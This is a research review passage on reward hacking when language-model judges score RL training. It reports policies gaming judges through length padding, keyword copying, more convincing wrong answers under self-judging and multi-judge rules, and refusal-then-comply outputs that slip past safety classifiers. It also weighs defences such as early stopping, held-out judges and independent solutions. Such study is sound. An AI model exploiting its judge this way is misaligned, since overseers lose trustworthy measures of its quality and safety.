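Length and layout mattered more when the judge graded long answers against rubrics. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the same outputs every 20 steps. On difficult medical questions, GPT-4o-mini's score rose to 72%, while Claude's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and averaged 28.2% between steps 400 and 600. On research questions, Claude's score fell from a peak of 67.5% to about 46%. By then every research answer hit the length limit,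 and many consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists. Claude's grades can also be wrong, but a fixed difference in strictness between the two judges would not make one score fall while the other rises.

The training reward had nearly saturated, averaging 98.0% on the medical training questions between steps 400 and 600, so it could hardly reflect any further change in quality. Group normalisation enlarges the small reward differences that remain within a group, so the policy can keep changing even when those differences no longer usefully separate better answers from worse ones.

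Optimisation can also exploit a judge's stylistic preferences. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a program that improved prompts instead of model weights. Copying the judge's favoured keywords was an easier way to raise the score than becoming more precise. The image generators in *Pref-GRPO* similarly began to produce oversaturated colours. People can also deliberately write text that misleads a judge, and this may work even on a judge that was reliable during training.

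### When the judge shares the policy's weights

A model that judges its own outputs can fail in two ways. The policy can learn to write answers that exploit the judge's errors, and an update to the shared weights can change the judge's standards.

Zhou trained Qwen3 models on their own verdicts. Each model wrote four answers to a mathematics question, accepted or rejected each one without a reference answer, and learned from the resulting pairs by direct preference optimisation. After two rounds, the 4-billion-parameter model accepted 93.8% of its answers to test questions, up from 71.6%, while its accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%.

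Zhou tested whether the model's judging standards or its answers had changed by having a frozen copy of the original model judge the wrong answers. On a sample of 128 questions, the frozen copy accepted 65% of the wrong answers written before training and 89% of those written after one round, so the answers had become more convincing. Models that had played no part in the training also accepted more wrong answers. Across the full test, Llama-3.1-8B's acceptance rate rose from 48% to 57%, and Gemma-3-12B's from 76% to 92%.

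The accuracy was low by design, because Zhou suppressed the model's written reasoning, and this left a lot of room for exploitation. If $a$ is the policy's accuracy, and the judge accepts a share $f$ of wrong answers and rejects a share $m$ of correct ones, its acceptance rate exceeds the accuracy by

$$(1-a)f - am \le 1-a.$$

At 20.9% accuracy, the largest possible gap was 79 points, and the actual gap was 73.5. When the models could reason and started with accuracies of 76% to 88%, the gap was only 9 to 13 points.

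Self-judging doesn't always fail. Two of Zhou's five runs with a Gemma policy showed no inflation, and people preferred the dialogue policy that Lee and colleagues trained on ratings from a frozen copy of its starting checkpoint. *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026) gives a theoretical argument for sharing weights when the judge has its own training objective. The argument assumes that training the judge and an editor constrains every direction in which the shared weights can move, in which case no small update can exploit the judge without affecting the judge's or the editor's objective. This is a strong assumption, and it doesn't hold in Zhou's setup, which had no separate objective to keep the judge accurate.

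### Whether a finer score helps or harms

A finer score provides a signal where printed ratings tie, but it also lets optimisation exploit the judge's small preferences. Suppose a judge adds 0.05 points for a cheerful opening, and the expected scores of a prompt's outputs all lie between 7.6 and 8.3. If the printed rating is roughly the nearest whole number, every output gets an 8, so neither the cheerful opening nor the output's quality affects training. Using the expected score as the reward lets both affect it.

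Coarse ratings give less protection when the outputs' expected scores vary more. If those scores are spread evenly between 7 and 9 and the cheerful opening adds 0.05 to each, about 5% of the outputs cross a rounding boundary and gain a full point, so the average rating still rises by 0.05. Rounding therefore hides a small bias mainly in groups where it also hides small differences in quality.

The closest experiment compares a judge's probability with a yes-or-no verdict from the same judge. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) used Jev, a commercial model that returns the probability that a response is harmful. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by GRPO with two different rewards, running each version twice. The first reward was the probability that the response was harmless. The second was 1 if the probability of harm was below one half and 0 otherwise.

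| Measure | Before training | Probability as reward | Hard verdict as reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests that succeed on HarmBench | 28.7% | 4.0%, 15.3% | 16.3%, 16.7% |
| Groups of eight with identical rewards | – | 70–75% | 92% |
| Typical spread of rewards in the other groups | – | 0.06 | 0.41 |

Probabilities produced a safer policy than hard verdicts in both runs, though the difference was small in the second. Lee, Moon and colleagues also tracked responses that Jev confidently passed but a separate safety model, Qwen3Guard, labelled unsafe. As a share of all responses to harmful prompts, these rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in the two runs with hard verdicts. In the main run with probabilities, the share fell from 1.48% to 0.54%. Group normalisation must have enlarged the small gaps between probabilities, but here that didn't make the policy exploit the judge more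 than hard verdicts did.

This evidence is encouraging but limited. It comes from one policy and two runs per reward, and checkpoints within a run often differed more than the reward types did. Qwen3Guard also overcounts harmful responses. In an audit of two other runs that used probabilities, people found harm in only 13.3% of the responses that Jev had confidently passed and Qwen3Guard had flagged as unsafe or controversial.

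Wang's policies exploited probabilities and Zhou's exploited accept-or-reject verdicts, so neither form of score prevents exploitation by itself. Zhang and colleagues compared true-or-false verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10 and found that ratings agreed better across repeated calls in seven of eight settings. However, a judge can repeat a bias as reliably as a correct verdict. No published experiment appears to have measured whether policies exploit expected scores more than printed ratings when the same judge rates from 1 to 10.

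### Restraining the policy and stopping early

A KL penalty limits how far the policy can move, whether or not the movement improves quality. In the model with padding, quality doesn't improve when $\beta$ is 0.25, improves by 1 when $\beta$ is 0.5, and improves by less than that when $\beta$ is 1. The best value depends on how biased the judge is, which the developer usually doesn't know. Zhou's training used direct preference optimisation, which also penalises departures from a reference model, but the penalty was too weak to stop the inflation. Wang used no penalty, so those results can't show how much one would have helped.

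Early stopping has clearer support. In Yang and colleagues' run on research questions, the score from Claude peaked at 67.5% near step 200 and averaged 50.4% between steps 400 and 600. Stopping at the peak would have kept the score about 17 points above that later average. Claude cost 20 times as much per token as the training judge, which is affordable for occasional checks but not for every output.

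The held-out judge must detect errors that the training judge misses. In one run where Lee, Moon and colleagues used WildGuard, an open safety classifier, as the reward, one of their two reference judges showed a significant increase in harmful responses that WildGuard had confidently passed, from 0.95% to 2.01%. The other, Qwen3Guard, showed no change. Most of the responses behind the increase opened with a refusal and then supplied the requested content. Of 310 such responses from late in training, Qwen3Guard labelled only 18 unsafe. A small human audit is therefore useful even when two language models agree. In the audit of the Jev runs, people labelled 10 confidently passed responses harmful, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 detected only one of them.

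### Stronger judges, several judges and an opponent

Larger judges from the same family were harder to fool in Wang's experiments. Wang estimated how often training turned a wrong answer that the judge would have rejected at the start into one it accepted. With the smaller policy, this happened to 98% of such answers for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge, 82% for the 3-billion one and 37% for the 7-billion one. Size did not predict the rate well across families, since it was 67% for a Llama judge with 8 billion parameters and 85% for an OLMo judge with 7 billion.

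Using several judges helps to the extent that their errors differ. If each judge's error has variance 1 and any two errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the average of $K$ scores has an error variance of

$$\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{K}.$$

If the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5, using three judges instead of one raises the quality gained from picking the best of 16 from 1.25 to 1.37. An unlimited number of judges would raise it only to 1.44, because adding judges can't remove the error they share.

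Zhou tried a stricter rule, which accepted an answer only if a Qwen, a Llama and a Gemma judge all accepted it. Before training with this rule as the reward, the three judges together accepted 41% of the policy's wrong answers. Afterwards they accepted 73%, and the policy was no more accurate. The policy had learned to write more plausible wrong answers, and a larger Qwen judge that had no part in the reward also accepted more of them, up from 56% to 85%.

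A critic can supply evidence that the judge would otherwise miss. Kenton and colleagues had the policy play two roles, one that solved the problem and one that criticised the solution before the judge voted. Peak accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.7%, and the policy kept that accuracy for much longer. Training on known answers reached 77.3%, so adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap. But the judge favoured long criticisms. Without a word limit, the criticisms grew longer and the critic won on almost all problems, so the researchers had to cap criticisms at 150 words or fewer.

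### Reference answers and independent solutions

A reference answer lets the judge check more than whether the policy's answer is plausible. If there is no reference answer, the judge can produce its own. Zhou first told a judge to recompute the answer and reject the policy's answer if uncertain, but the judge still accepted 72% of the policy's wrong answers. It accepted 1.2% of them when it had to write down its own answer before comparing the two, with the policy's answer still in view.

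The improvement comes from the judge solving the problem independently. If the policy's answer doesn't influence the judge, and the judge accepts only answers that exactly match its own, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, so its false acceptance rate can't exceed its own error rate on those problems. Zhou then trained the policy with a reward from a judge that never saw the policy's answer, and it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. This reward prevented exploitation, but the policy's accuracy stayed about the same.

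The method needs a capable judge and an answer that it can compare exactly. On the coding problems, committing to a solution first made the 1.7-billion-parameter judge slightly worse, because most of its solutions were wrong. Many different summaries or pieces of advice can be good, so it is also unclear what a judge should commit to before rating one.

### Risk-averse scores and changing the reward

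A risk-averse mean lowers the score when the judge assigns some probability to low ratings, so it can help only when the judge's rating is uncertain. The most damaging errors may be the ones made with high confidence. In tests before any training, Jev gave a pass with at least 0.93 confidence to 30 of 267 responses that people had labelled harmful. A penalty for spread would barely change such scores. None of these training studies tested a risk-averse reward.

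Periodically retraining the judge on human labels of the policy's recent outputs could correct confident errors, but there is little direct evidence on how well this works. Replacing the judge with a newer version may change very little. When Jev's developer released an update, the new version made 29 confident misses on the same test, compared with 30 for the old one.

Without retraining anything, Yang and colleagues changed the reward by removing a random 30% or 50% of the rubric's criteria at each step, so a template that satisfied one generic criterion no longer earned a reward every time. All outputs to the same prompt were scored on the same remaining criteria. With the 8-billion-parameter policy and half of the criteria removed, the average score Claude gave the outputs late in training rose from 50.4% to 57.4% on research questions and from 28.2% to 30.1% on medical ones. Peak scores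 hardly rose, and scores still fell after the peak, by 16.4 points instead of 21.5 on research questions. Each setting was run only once, so the smaller gains are uncertain. The method also requires separate criteria, so it can't be used with a single overall rating from 1 to 10.
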